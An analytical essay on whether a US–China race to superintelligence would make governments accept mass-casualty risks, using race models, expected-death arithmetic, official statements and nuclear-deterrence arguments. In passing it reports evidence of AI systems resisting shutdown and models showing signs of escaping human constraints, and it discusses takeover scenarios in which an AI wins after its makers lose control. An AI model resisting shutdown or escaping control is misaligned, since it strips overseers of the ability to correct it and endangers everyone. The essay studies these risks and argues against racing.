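# Would a race to superintelligence make nations accept large human costs?

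## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. As of December 2026, nobody has built it. Many writers on AI strategy expect the first state or company to build it to gain great power over all the others. Some of them conclude from this that states competing to get there first will accept deaths, or a risk of mass death, that they would otherwise refuse. The evidence on this claim comes from game theory, experiments, surveys, the behaviour of AI companies and the history of the nuclear arms race.

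The main rivals are the United States and China, and in both countries private companies build the AI. The best-known American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the leading Chinese ones include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The Americans have a small lead, meaning the gap in AI capability between the first state or company and the next. In ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, the China specialist Samm Sacks calls it "narrow and fragile". Moonshot's model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth two months later. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, puts the lead at four months, though only over Chinese models that anyone may download. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that many leaders of the top laboratories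 believe today's methods will keep working, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical.

These writers discuss loss of control more than any other danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. When the report came out in February, AI systems lacked the capabilities for this. By August, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers had evidence of some of the abilities involved, such as resisting shutdown, but no evidence that any system could bring about a full loss of control.

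Losing control of AI does not necessarily mean that people die. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*: human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future but may live on in material comfort.

### Where the claim comes from

The clearest statement of the claim is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former head of Google Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper warns that officials in an AI race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. It compares this thinking to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war.

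They compare this with a story about the first atomic bomb, in which some of the scientists feared that the test might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how large a risk was acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations put the real risk lower. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times Compton's limit.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an earlier, more quantitative version of the claim. Military leaders might believe that a new AI weapon carries a 10% chance of causing human extinction, but that without it they have a 99% chance of losing a war. On this account, rational leaders may accept the 10% risk of extinction.

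Whether they should depends on how bad they think each outcome is. Let E be how bad extinction is and W how bad defeat is. Holding back carries a 99% chance of defeat, so its expected harm is 0.99W. Going ahead carries a 10% chance of extinction, so its expected harm is 0.1E, assuming the weapon removes the danger of defeat. Going ahead is the better bet whenever E is less than 9.9 times W. A leader who cares only about the nation, and thinks defeat would end it, rates the two outcomes about equally and takes the gamble. A leader who counts every human life the same, and expects defeat to kill ten million people, rates extinction 800 times worse and refuses. The chance of defeat matters as much as these values do. If it were only 10%, a leader would have to think defeat worse than extinction for the gamble to make sense.

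Both works describe what officials could or may do. In these passages neither cites an official who has reasoned this way about AI.

### Six premises

To get from that possibility to a prediction about real governments, one needs the following.

1. States are racing. A race is a competition in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will arrive first, so a large AI budget does not prove that one exists. What the American and Chinese governments say, spend and forbid bears on this premise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

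2. Their leaders think the lead is worth a great deal. In the strongest version they expect a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out how much that requires: military capability would have to jump suddenly, before rivals could catch up or interfere, and the new system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Government strategy papers and leaders' speeches show what they believe about this, which need not be what is true.

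3. Speed costs safety. Rendall and colleagues argue that it is faster and easier to build AI of human-level generality without regard for its safety than to build it safely. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), go further and treat ranking safety below speed as part of what racing is. That makes this premise true by definition, at the price of making it harder to establish that anyone is racing. The record of AI companies under commercial pressure is the best available test.

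4. Competition makes that trade attractive, even to a government that would rather everyone slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays each side whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, restraint is best for each side if, and only if, it expects the other to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence poses a trust dilemma. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has four possible outcomes, which depend on how far ahead one state is and how costly the two think a catastrophe would be. In only one of the four does fear of the rival outweigh fear of catastrophe on both sides. Other formal models, and experiments in which people play out a race, bear on this too.

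5. Leaders will pay in lives. Skipping a safety test is a long way from accepting that people will die. The nuclear arms race offers the closest historical evidence, both in what governments did to their own people and in the losses that leaders were ready to suffer in a war. Surveys and interviews give some idea of the risks that people say they accept now.

6. Nothing at home or abroad stops them. At home the obstacles are voters, courts, legislators and officials who refuse to go along. Abroad, a rival might launch a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop another state from gaining a future advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already restrains the great powers. Or the rivals might bargain over pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development so that safety work can keep up. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports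 that on November 20, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

The full claim needs all six to be true. If each had an 80% chance, independently of the others, the chance of all six would be about 26%. But they are not independent, and some conflict with others. Katzke and Futerman build their case on this conflict. The more powerful a leader expects superintelligence to be, the more that leader has to fear from racing to build it. A superintelligence that could overpower the armed forces of a nuclear state could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it. Rivals would have a strong reason to attack before anyone finished it. The sudden leap in ability that would make a lead decisive would also, in theory, make control hardest to keep.

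Leaders' beliefs about the technology also affect whether they would see a reason to gamble with human survival. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into a dominance doctrine (the first to build superintelligence will control it and gain overwhelming power), an extinction doctrine (humanity will lose control of it and probably die out) and a replacement doctrine (AI will take over much human work but leave geopolitics and the economy recognisable). A leader who held any one of these without reservation would see no reason to gamble, because there is no risk to accept under the dominance doctrine, no prize under the extinction doctrine, and neither under the replacement doctrine. The "Better dead than Red" gambler has to believe both that the prize is decisive and that control will probably succeed but might fail. Many experts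 hedge across the doctrines in this way, as the paper notes, but it is much less clear whether heads of government do.

### Who bears the cost, and how leaders accept it

Human cost here means deaths, injury or lasting harm to people, whether certain or only risked. It can fall on a state's own people, as when governments building nuclear weapons exposed their workers and citizens to radiation. It can also fall on a rival's people, for example in a preventive attack on a data centre and the war that might follow, or on everyone in a shared catastrophe, whoever caused it.

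Leaders can also impose a cost in different states of mind. In a knowing sacrifice, a leader goes ahead while expecting people to die as a result. In an accepted gamble, a leader goes ahead while believing there is a real chance that many people will die. In an unexamined risk, a leader goes ahead without having weighed the danger, or while disbelieving it.

In the first of three invented cases, a government can finish its superintelligence a year sooner by running a chip factory without filters. It knows that the waste will kill 1% of the 20,000 people in the next town, or about 200. Nobody can tell which residents will die, but the chance that all of them survive is effectively zero (0.99^20,000). The government would be knowingly sacrificing its own people, even though each resident faces only a 1% risk.

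A second government can save the same year by skipping tests. Its advisers estimate a 1% chance that the untested system will kill everyone on Earth, and the leader believes them and accepts the gamble. A resident of the same town faces the same 1% risk as before, but now there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does, including the leader.

A third government's advisers give the same warning about the same system, but its leader dismisses the warning as science fiction and goes ahead. The public is in as much danger as under the second government, but this leader does not believe there is a cost and so has not accepted one. Rendall and colleagues think this reaction is likely because policymakers have no concrete evidence of superintelligence and no experience of dealing with it, and may dismiss the whole subject.

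The second and third governments look alike from outside because they skip the same tests in the same year. Telling them apart would require evidence of what their leaders heard, believed and said in private. So proof that a company or a government cut safety work does not by itself prove that it would accept deaths. The difference between the two governments matters because better evidence of the danger might change the third leader's mind, while the second leader already accepts the evidence and would need a change in the situation, such as good reason to think that the rival had stopped.

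Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. A leader who forbids advisers to estimate the danger is, strictly speaking, running an unexamined risk, but the order makes sense only if the leader suspects what they would find. Almost nobody would knowingly sacrifice everyone for a lead, because no one would be left to hold it. When the danger is a shared catastrophe, the realistic possibilities are therefore the gamble and the unexamined risk.

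Some heads of AI companies describe themselves as making something close to the accepted gamble. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put at 10–25% the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would go on without him. As company heads, they do not command armies or answer to voters.

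### Eighty million expected deaths

Risk analysts compare a gamble with a certain loss by multiplying the number of people who would die by the chance that they will. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths. A 10% chance means 800 million, and even Compton's three in a million would mean 24,000 with today's population. These figures assume that the disaster kills everyone. If only one in four losses of control killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, a 1% risk of losing control would mean 20 million expected deaths.

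A 1% risk of killing 8 billion people gives an average of 80 million deaths, although the actual toll would be either zero or 8 billion. An argument from a dispute over particle physics implies that this average, if anything, understates how bad the gamble is. Critics had feared that RHIC, an American collider, might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, and physicists replied with calculations of how small the chance was. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* takes a chance of two in a hundred million of killing 6 billion people, which gives 120 expected deaths. It argues that because rational people are normally averse to risk, the gamble is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Anyone who calls the gamble acceptable must therefore also be ready to accept an experiment that is sure to kill 120. By the same test, a leader may run the 1% risk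 only if killing 80 million people for certain would also be acceptable.

Yet a leader might well find the gamble easier to accept than one million certain deaths, although by this measure it is eighty times worse. Those deaths would bring funerals, inquiries and perhaps a trial. With the gamble, by far the most likely result is that nobody dies and the leader takes credit for winning, and if it fails, nobody survives to blame the leader.

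A probability of extinction also leaves more room for wishful thinking than a body count does. Nobody can measure how often superintelligence kills everyone, so a leader has to rely on judgement, and experts disagree. The estimates of extinction risk that Amadori and colleagues reproduce run from 0% (Yann LeCun) through 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to more than 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). LeCun and Hinton have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. A leader who wants a low number can therefore get one from an eminent scientist. Even a leader who had knowingly accepted the gamble can stop examining the risk after one briefing.

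Each government is also likely to consider only the risk it takes itself. If two states each took an independent 1% risk, the world would face a combined risk of almost 2%, and ten such risks would combine to about 9.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to a global game of Russian roulette.

There is a weak case for the leader's preference. A government that picks out a million people to die sacrifices them for everyone else's advantage, and they have a complaint that nobody can answer. The gamble singles out no one, and the people exposed to it might share in the benefits. But if the million victims were chosen by a worldwide lottery, nobody would be singled out in advance either. Each person's chance of dying would be 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 100 in the gamble, so anyone who cared only about staying alive would choose the lottery.

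*Catastrophe aversion* (Treich and Rheinberger, 2016) compares one accident that kills many people with many accidents that kill one person each, with the same total deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich's review of studies on such questions, found more evidence against a special aversion to the single large disaster than for it. A leader who feels no particular horror at the gamble may therefore be quite ordinary. But someone who is indifferent between the two patterns would still have to consider the gamble as bad as 80 million scattered deaths. To consider it less bad than one million, they would have to discount deaths by a factor of eighty because they happen together, and the review's finding doesn't support that. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, which an industrial accident does not.

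A better defence starts from what the rival will do. Suppose the rival would otherwise go ahead alone, with a 2% chance of killing everyone. A government that built superintelligence first, with a 1% chance, would cut expected deaths from 160 million to 80 million and could claim to be saving lives. This works only if the rival would go ahead and if racing does not increase the danger on both sides. The rival's leader can make the same argument, and they cannot both be right about whose project is safer. The argument also sets no upper limit on risk, so it would justify taking a 30% risk to prevent a rival from taking a 31% risk.

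## Are the United States and China racing, and for what?

The United States and China compete over AI in several ways, most of which do not involve superintelligence. Companies in both countries want the same customers. Both governments want AI used in factories, hospitals and offices, because a country can grow faster by using the technology well, whoever invented it. Their armed forces want it for drones, targeting and command. A race to superintelligence would be a separate contest to build one system first, in the belief that it will decide all the other contests. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) cites Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, who count five separate US–China races.

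Coming second is worse in some of these contests than in others. A company that comes second in a market still has a business, and a country that adopts AI two years late loses two years of faster growth. Losing an arms race can mean losing a war, but a state that falls behind in one weapon can often make up for it with others. A leader who would risk mass death to get ahead has to believe the stronger claim that the winner will gain a decisive advantage.

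If a government thought it was building the decisive weapon, one would expect it to act as the United States did with the atomic bomb, gathering the scientists and materials into one project, classifying the research and keeping the results from everyone else. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy or technology controls on that scale in AI. Chinese companies publish models that anyone may download, and the White House has urged American companies to do the same. Publishing does not prove a lack of ambition, since a company that trails the leader can win users that way, but it would be odd for a government with that belief to allow it.

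### What American leaders have said and done

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. In the foreword, which TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes, Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's measures were mostly industrial, and included energy infrastructure, data centres, chip factories, less regulation, and open American models so that the world would not rely on Chinese ones. The plan mentioned neither artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person, nor losing control of superhuman AI. It did acknowledge that "frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and asked agencies to prioritise research on controlling them.

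Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, told TIME he thought most officials considered an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI at an accelerating pace, "overblown and unlikely to happen". So in 2025 the administration talked of a race but doubted the process that would make it a race to superintelligence. Some of its members also treated caution as a way to lose the race. In Paris that February, Vice President J.D. Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

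The previous administration, under Joe Biden, had looked at the danger more closely. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, started a planning exercise in which officials from several departments played out an AI race between the two countries. The details remain classified. Sullivan told TIME that he came to regard a catastrophic failure of control as "a distinct possibility". He saw no conflict between safety and winning, asking "what's the point of winning the race?" if the resulting AI works against the people who built it.

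By 2026 American officials were talking about superintelligence by name and describing the stakes in much starker terms. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A Chinese account of the same speech, ifeng's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), adds that he ranked this above worries about safety or unemployment and described himself as one of the key people in charge of American AI policy.

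He went further on September 8, at an event held by the right-wing outlet Breitbart, and came close to defining decisive advantage. He said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). *美财长急了* (Sina Finance, 2026) reports him adding that even a $1.5 trillion defence budget and a missile shield could not then protect the United States.

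Trump made the same point with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote from a New York Times report of September 14. A week later he dismissed fears that robots would attack people, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The next day, Datoc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* that the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader.

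The Trump administration softened its tone in November. Early that month, Reuters quoted Trump saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. In a November 10 speech, covered by The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two countries would keep competing but had to reduce the risks together. Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, and a day later he announced the "joint guardrails" with Xi.

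When Trump and Xi met in September, they agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to a longer version of the November story in ChinaTechNews. This may be the most revealing of these remarks, because a head of government gives the lead as his reason for holding back on safety. But these statements don't show that Trump thought the guardrails would save any lives, and he had spent that month calling the danger imaginary.

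American conduct is also less consistent than the speeches suggest. The administration strictly controls exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but it has made an exception for Nvidia's H200, a highly capable chip. That exception would be hard to justify if the government believed nothing mattered except winning the race, and Rendall and colleagues count it as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

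### What China appears to want

Chinese leaders mostly present AI as a means of economic growth. In a 2017 plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it issued guidelines called "AI Plus", which call for AI-equipped devices and software agents to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets without building superintelligence. In May 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States should work together to develop and govern AI, ifeng reports.

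Some Chinese companies have larger aims. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's cloud-computing conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the final goal. His roadmap had three stages: AI that learns from people, AI that acts on their behalf, and AI that improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba sells computing power, so Wu has a commercial motive to promote a future that needs vast amounts of it. American laboratories have the same motive, and that does not make their plans less real. But a company's roadmap shows only that the government tolerates such plans, not that it has ordered them.

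In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Since the party controls the journal, Chinese leaders could hardly claim later that nobody had raised the danger. It is harder to tell from the essay whether China is racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that governments which take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that military predominance is at stake. If he is right, alarm in Beijing could come just before China speeds up its AI development, though it could equally come before a deal.

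Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing because of how it talks and behaves, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because a secret programme would leave little trace in speeches. A country short of advanced chips may also look unwilling to race when it is only unable to. A larger supply of chips would test this. If the government gave them to one closed project, it would be racing. If they went to many companies that kept publishing their models, the economic reading would look right.

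### From faster research to a disarmed rival

*Situational Awareness* makes the best-known case that whoever builds superintelligence first would gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe much the same route to that advantage, but they think any attempt to win such a monopoly would provoke sabotage.

The path to superintelligence begins with AI that can do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and then 10,000 copies of it. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even if they only sped up research tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year, and the systems built that year would do the next round of research.

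Aschenbrenner expects the resulting superintelligence to be used to develop weapons. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would build factories that build more robots, so the leading country could also produce the new weapons in enormous numbers.

He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological gap does in war. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If a century of progress takes ten years, each calendar year brings ten years' worth, so a lead of two or three years opens a gap as large as the one between the coalition and Iraq.

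By the same arithmetic, a four-month lead, roughly what the United States has over China's downloadable models, amounts to a little over three years of technology. Gaps that large are common between rival armies. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive, because if the intelligence explosion is fast enough, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. The leader could then cripple the other side's forces by hacking them, before building any new weapons. His argument therefore depends on an explosion much faster than the tenfold case.

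Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence in place, from a "strategic monopoly", which would end deterrence. Aschenbrenner expects a strategic monopoly. He predicts that better sensors would find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines, and that swarms of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border and sabotage the weapons. If any weapons survived and were launched, missile defences would stop them, with robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

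### Would a lead be decisive?

The political scientist James Fearon disputes this last step in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" loosely, so his argument covers everything from today's systems to superintelligence. Before nuclear weapons existed, an attacker had to defeat a country's army to destroy the country, but a nuclear state can do it without defeating the army first. This is why North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, is secure against invasion. Faster growth and better drones would not change that. To change it, the leader in AI would have to destroy practically all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, or stop practically all of them in flight or at the border.

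Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear weapons, and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two would survive. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the odds of success when thousands of untried steps all have to go right.

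These odds also assume that the weapons fail independently, but one flaw in a command network might disable all of them at once. Fearon proposes isolating nuclear command systems from other networks much more rigorously than states do now. He adds that the effects of an attack on communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

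The defender can meanwhile make the attacker's task harder at moderate cost by adding decoys, choosing routes at random, putting missile submarines in large inland lakes, or hiding weapons on the seabed or inside the attacker's territory. Fearon asks why a state that cannot keep drugs out should expect to keep out small nuclear devices. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence can stop, apparently in part because of worries about American defences. These measures carry risks such as accidents and hasty decisions in a crisis, but they would preserve deterrence.

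As far as anyone can judge in advance, Fearon has the stronger argument about disarming strikes. A state that started on countermeasures now would be very hard to disarm in the first years of a rival's lead. One could object that Fearon is guessing at the limits of something far cleverer than he is, which Rendall and colleagues compare to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals. But he points out that if writers may assume any ability at all, the case for racing fails too, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

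A lead would still have considerable value. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and that the first side to use AI well could take or hold marginal territory. Such gains are worth competing for in the way states have always competed over weapons, but they would not justify a 10% risk of extinction.

A lead also has to last long enough to be used. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner shares this concern. In 2024 he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or a finished system. He concludes that the laboratories should improve their security, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the race is not worth winning. Turning an idea into a weapon ready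 for use also takes time. Fearon expects factories, training and quarrels inside organisations to slow the leader down, because even with superintelligence, thousands of people would still have to be persuaded to change what they do.

The argument for a decisive advantage also depends on the builder controlling what it has built. Hendrycks and colleagues think that with present safeguards, if people started an intelligence explosion at full speed, loss of control would be "highly likely and the default". The AI would then be the winner. A government that got there first and lost control could not use the AI to impose its will on anyone, and its lead would only have brought disaster sooner.

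Aschenbrenner takes this danger seriously and sees it as a second reason to want a lead. He argues that a country two years ahead could use six months of its lead to work on safety, while a country two months ahead could not stop at all without risking its lead. Rendall and colleagues answer that this works only if the leader actually uses the time for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. The argument is also self-defeating in a close race, because if both sides speed up to gain time for safety, neither gains any.

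### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race was dangerous even if nobody was yet racing. Such language could crowd out careful discussion of how to make AI broadly beneficial, encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and raise the risk of real conflict.

A race can begin without bad faith on either side. Suppose American officials announce that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world. Chinese officials who had seen AI as a tool for factories and hospitals now have reason to worry that it may be more powerful than they had thought, and that the United States intends to develop it first. They raise spending and tighten secrecy. The American officials then cite both as proof that they were right. Now both sides are racing, and each can honestly say that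 it is reacting to the other.

In a later chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Some of these people probably believe the story, while others have something to gain from it. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing" and, as TIME reports, called for Trump to slash regulations. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a familiar example. American politicians insisted that the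 Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it was well behind, but the United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles.

When Aschenbrenner wrote his essay in 2024, he did not think China was racing yet. He wrote about what would happen once its Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and urged Americans to assume that a full Chinese effort would come. If enough Americans acted on that advice, it would be hard to tell afterwards whether he had predicted the Chinese effort or helped cause it.

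The competition is real. DeepSeek's model was good, and the American lead is small. Ó hÉigeartaigh applies the word "fiction" to the claim about what China wants the technology for. There is no direct evidence so far that American speeches have changed Chinese policy, but Chinese media do report them. Sina Finance published Bessent's September remark the next day under a headline that described him as panicking, and ifeng, in its headline on his June speech, accused him of talking wildly.

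### If the belief is sincere, tactical or mistaken

A leader who sincerely expects the winner to take everything has a motive for the accepted gamble, but is gambling only if they also believe in the danger. Katzke and Futerman point out that the same sudden leap creates both the prize and the danger. An official who says that nothing else will matter if China wins, but calls the explosion overblown, accepts the theory's account of victory without its account of disaster. That official would be taking an unexamined risk. Ball's description of the administration fits that pattern, but it dates from 2025, and the same administration has since opened talks with China about "superintelligence".

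The race talk may also be tactical. Sina Finance reports that some analysts saw Bessent's September remark as a reply to Americans who oppose new data centres. Trump had warned a month earlier that such opposition could give China the advantage. In June Bessent said China was willing to talk about AI because the United States was ahead. If he wants the lead mainly for leverage in negotiations, we can infer very little from his remarks about how many lives he would risk to keep it. The remarks may still limit his choices, because he would find it awkward to defend a six-month pause after telling voters that nothing else would matter if China won.

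Or leaders may be sincere but wrong. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for peace than its actual capabilities. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence but a president is not persuaded, the president may still accept a terrible risk for a prize that does not exist.

Foreign governments have to guess which of these they are facing. A Chinese planner cannot tell whether Bessent meant it when he said that nothing else would matter, and the cautious assumption is that he did.

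## How competition can make less safety the rational choice

A government that assumes the worst about its rival still has to decide how much safety to give up to stay ahead. The usual starting point for studying that choice is a short mathematical model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in a journal in 2016).

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works, so a winner that chose 0.6 has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of causing a disaster that hits every team. The losers' precautions don't reduce this risk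 because those teams never finish their AIs.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much worse it considers that outcome than its own success. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins. At e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

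### A race between two teams

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and one leads by a gap D. The leader has chosen a safety level s. To overtake, the follower has to set its own safety just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, and since its own success is worth 1, overtaking is worth about s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower is indifferent when

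s − D = (1 − e)s, which gives s = D/e.

The leader sets its safety level at D/e, capped at 1, because the follower would gain by overtaking if the level were higher, and a lower level would add risk without benefiting the leader.

With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader raises its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could draw level by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but it would gain nothing. Its 30% chance of success would be worth the same to it as the leader's 60% chance, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own. With the same gap and enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

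In the 40% case, both teams would do better if the follower kept a promise not to overtake. The leader could then choose complete safety, which would raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5. But the follower could break its promise, set its safety just under 0.7, and win, which would raise its own payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.7. The leader can foresee this, so without a way to enforce the promise, its payoff goes back to 0.6.

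According to the formula, halving enmity increases the leader's safety as much as doubling the gap does. American policy has mostly tried to widen the gap, for example through export controls on chips. If a government really believes that nothing else would matter if the other side won, its enmity is close to 1, and it needs a very large lead before caution is rational.

### More teams, and what they know about each other

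Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. The table gives the chance of disaster at full enmity, calculated from the paper's formulas. Capability here varies at random between 0 and 2, so the gap between teams can be up to twice the most a team could gain by abandoning safety.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
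|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

A race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. Each team then has little reason to cut safety, since a small cut will rarely change who wins but makes a disaster more likely if that team does win. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks, because a team's recklessness hurts it only if it wins, and a weak team seldom does. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which a small cut in safety is enough to overtake a rival.

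The paper argues that AI research in 2013 was close to the case where teams do not know their own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. This describes the field less well now that companies compare their models on the same tests.

Extra teams usually add danger, as the table shows, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

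The last two rows can also switch order. When enmity is 0.5 and capability varies only between 0 and 0.5, two teams face a 78% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability, and a 67% chance if each knows both teams' capabilities.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain more generally when knowledge does harm. In their model, luck also affects who wins, so the state with the higher score can lose. How much luck matters depends on decisiveness, their term for how reliably a lead in performance (capability minus safety) wins the race. This is different from a decisive advantage, which concerns what the winner can do afterwards. With a performance lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 86% at 6, and almost always at 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety level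 approaches D/e, so the older model is a special case of theirs.

States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically to get ahead. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. If luck largely settles the race, cutting safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, even when the two are level, so neither has much reason to do it.

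The space race and South Africa's nuclear programme illustrate this mechanism. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full view in October 1957, and the United States, which had let its own satellite project drift, put one in orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990, and no rival raced to match it. These cases do not test the mechanism. Nobody measured decisiveness in either, and a failed satellite launch does not threaten the whole world.

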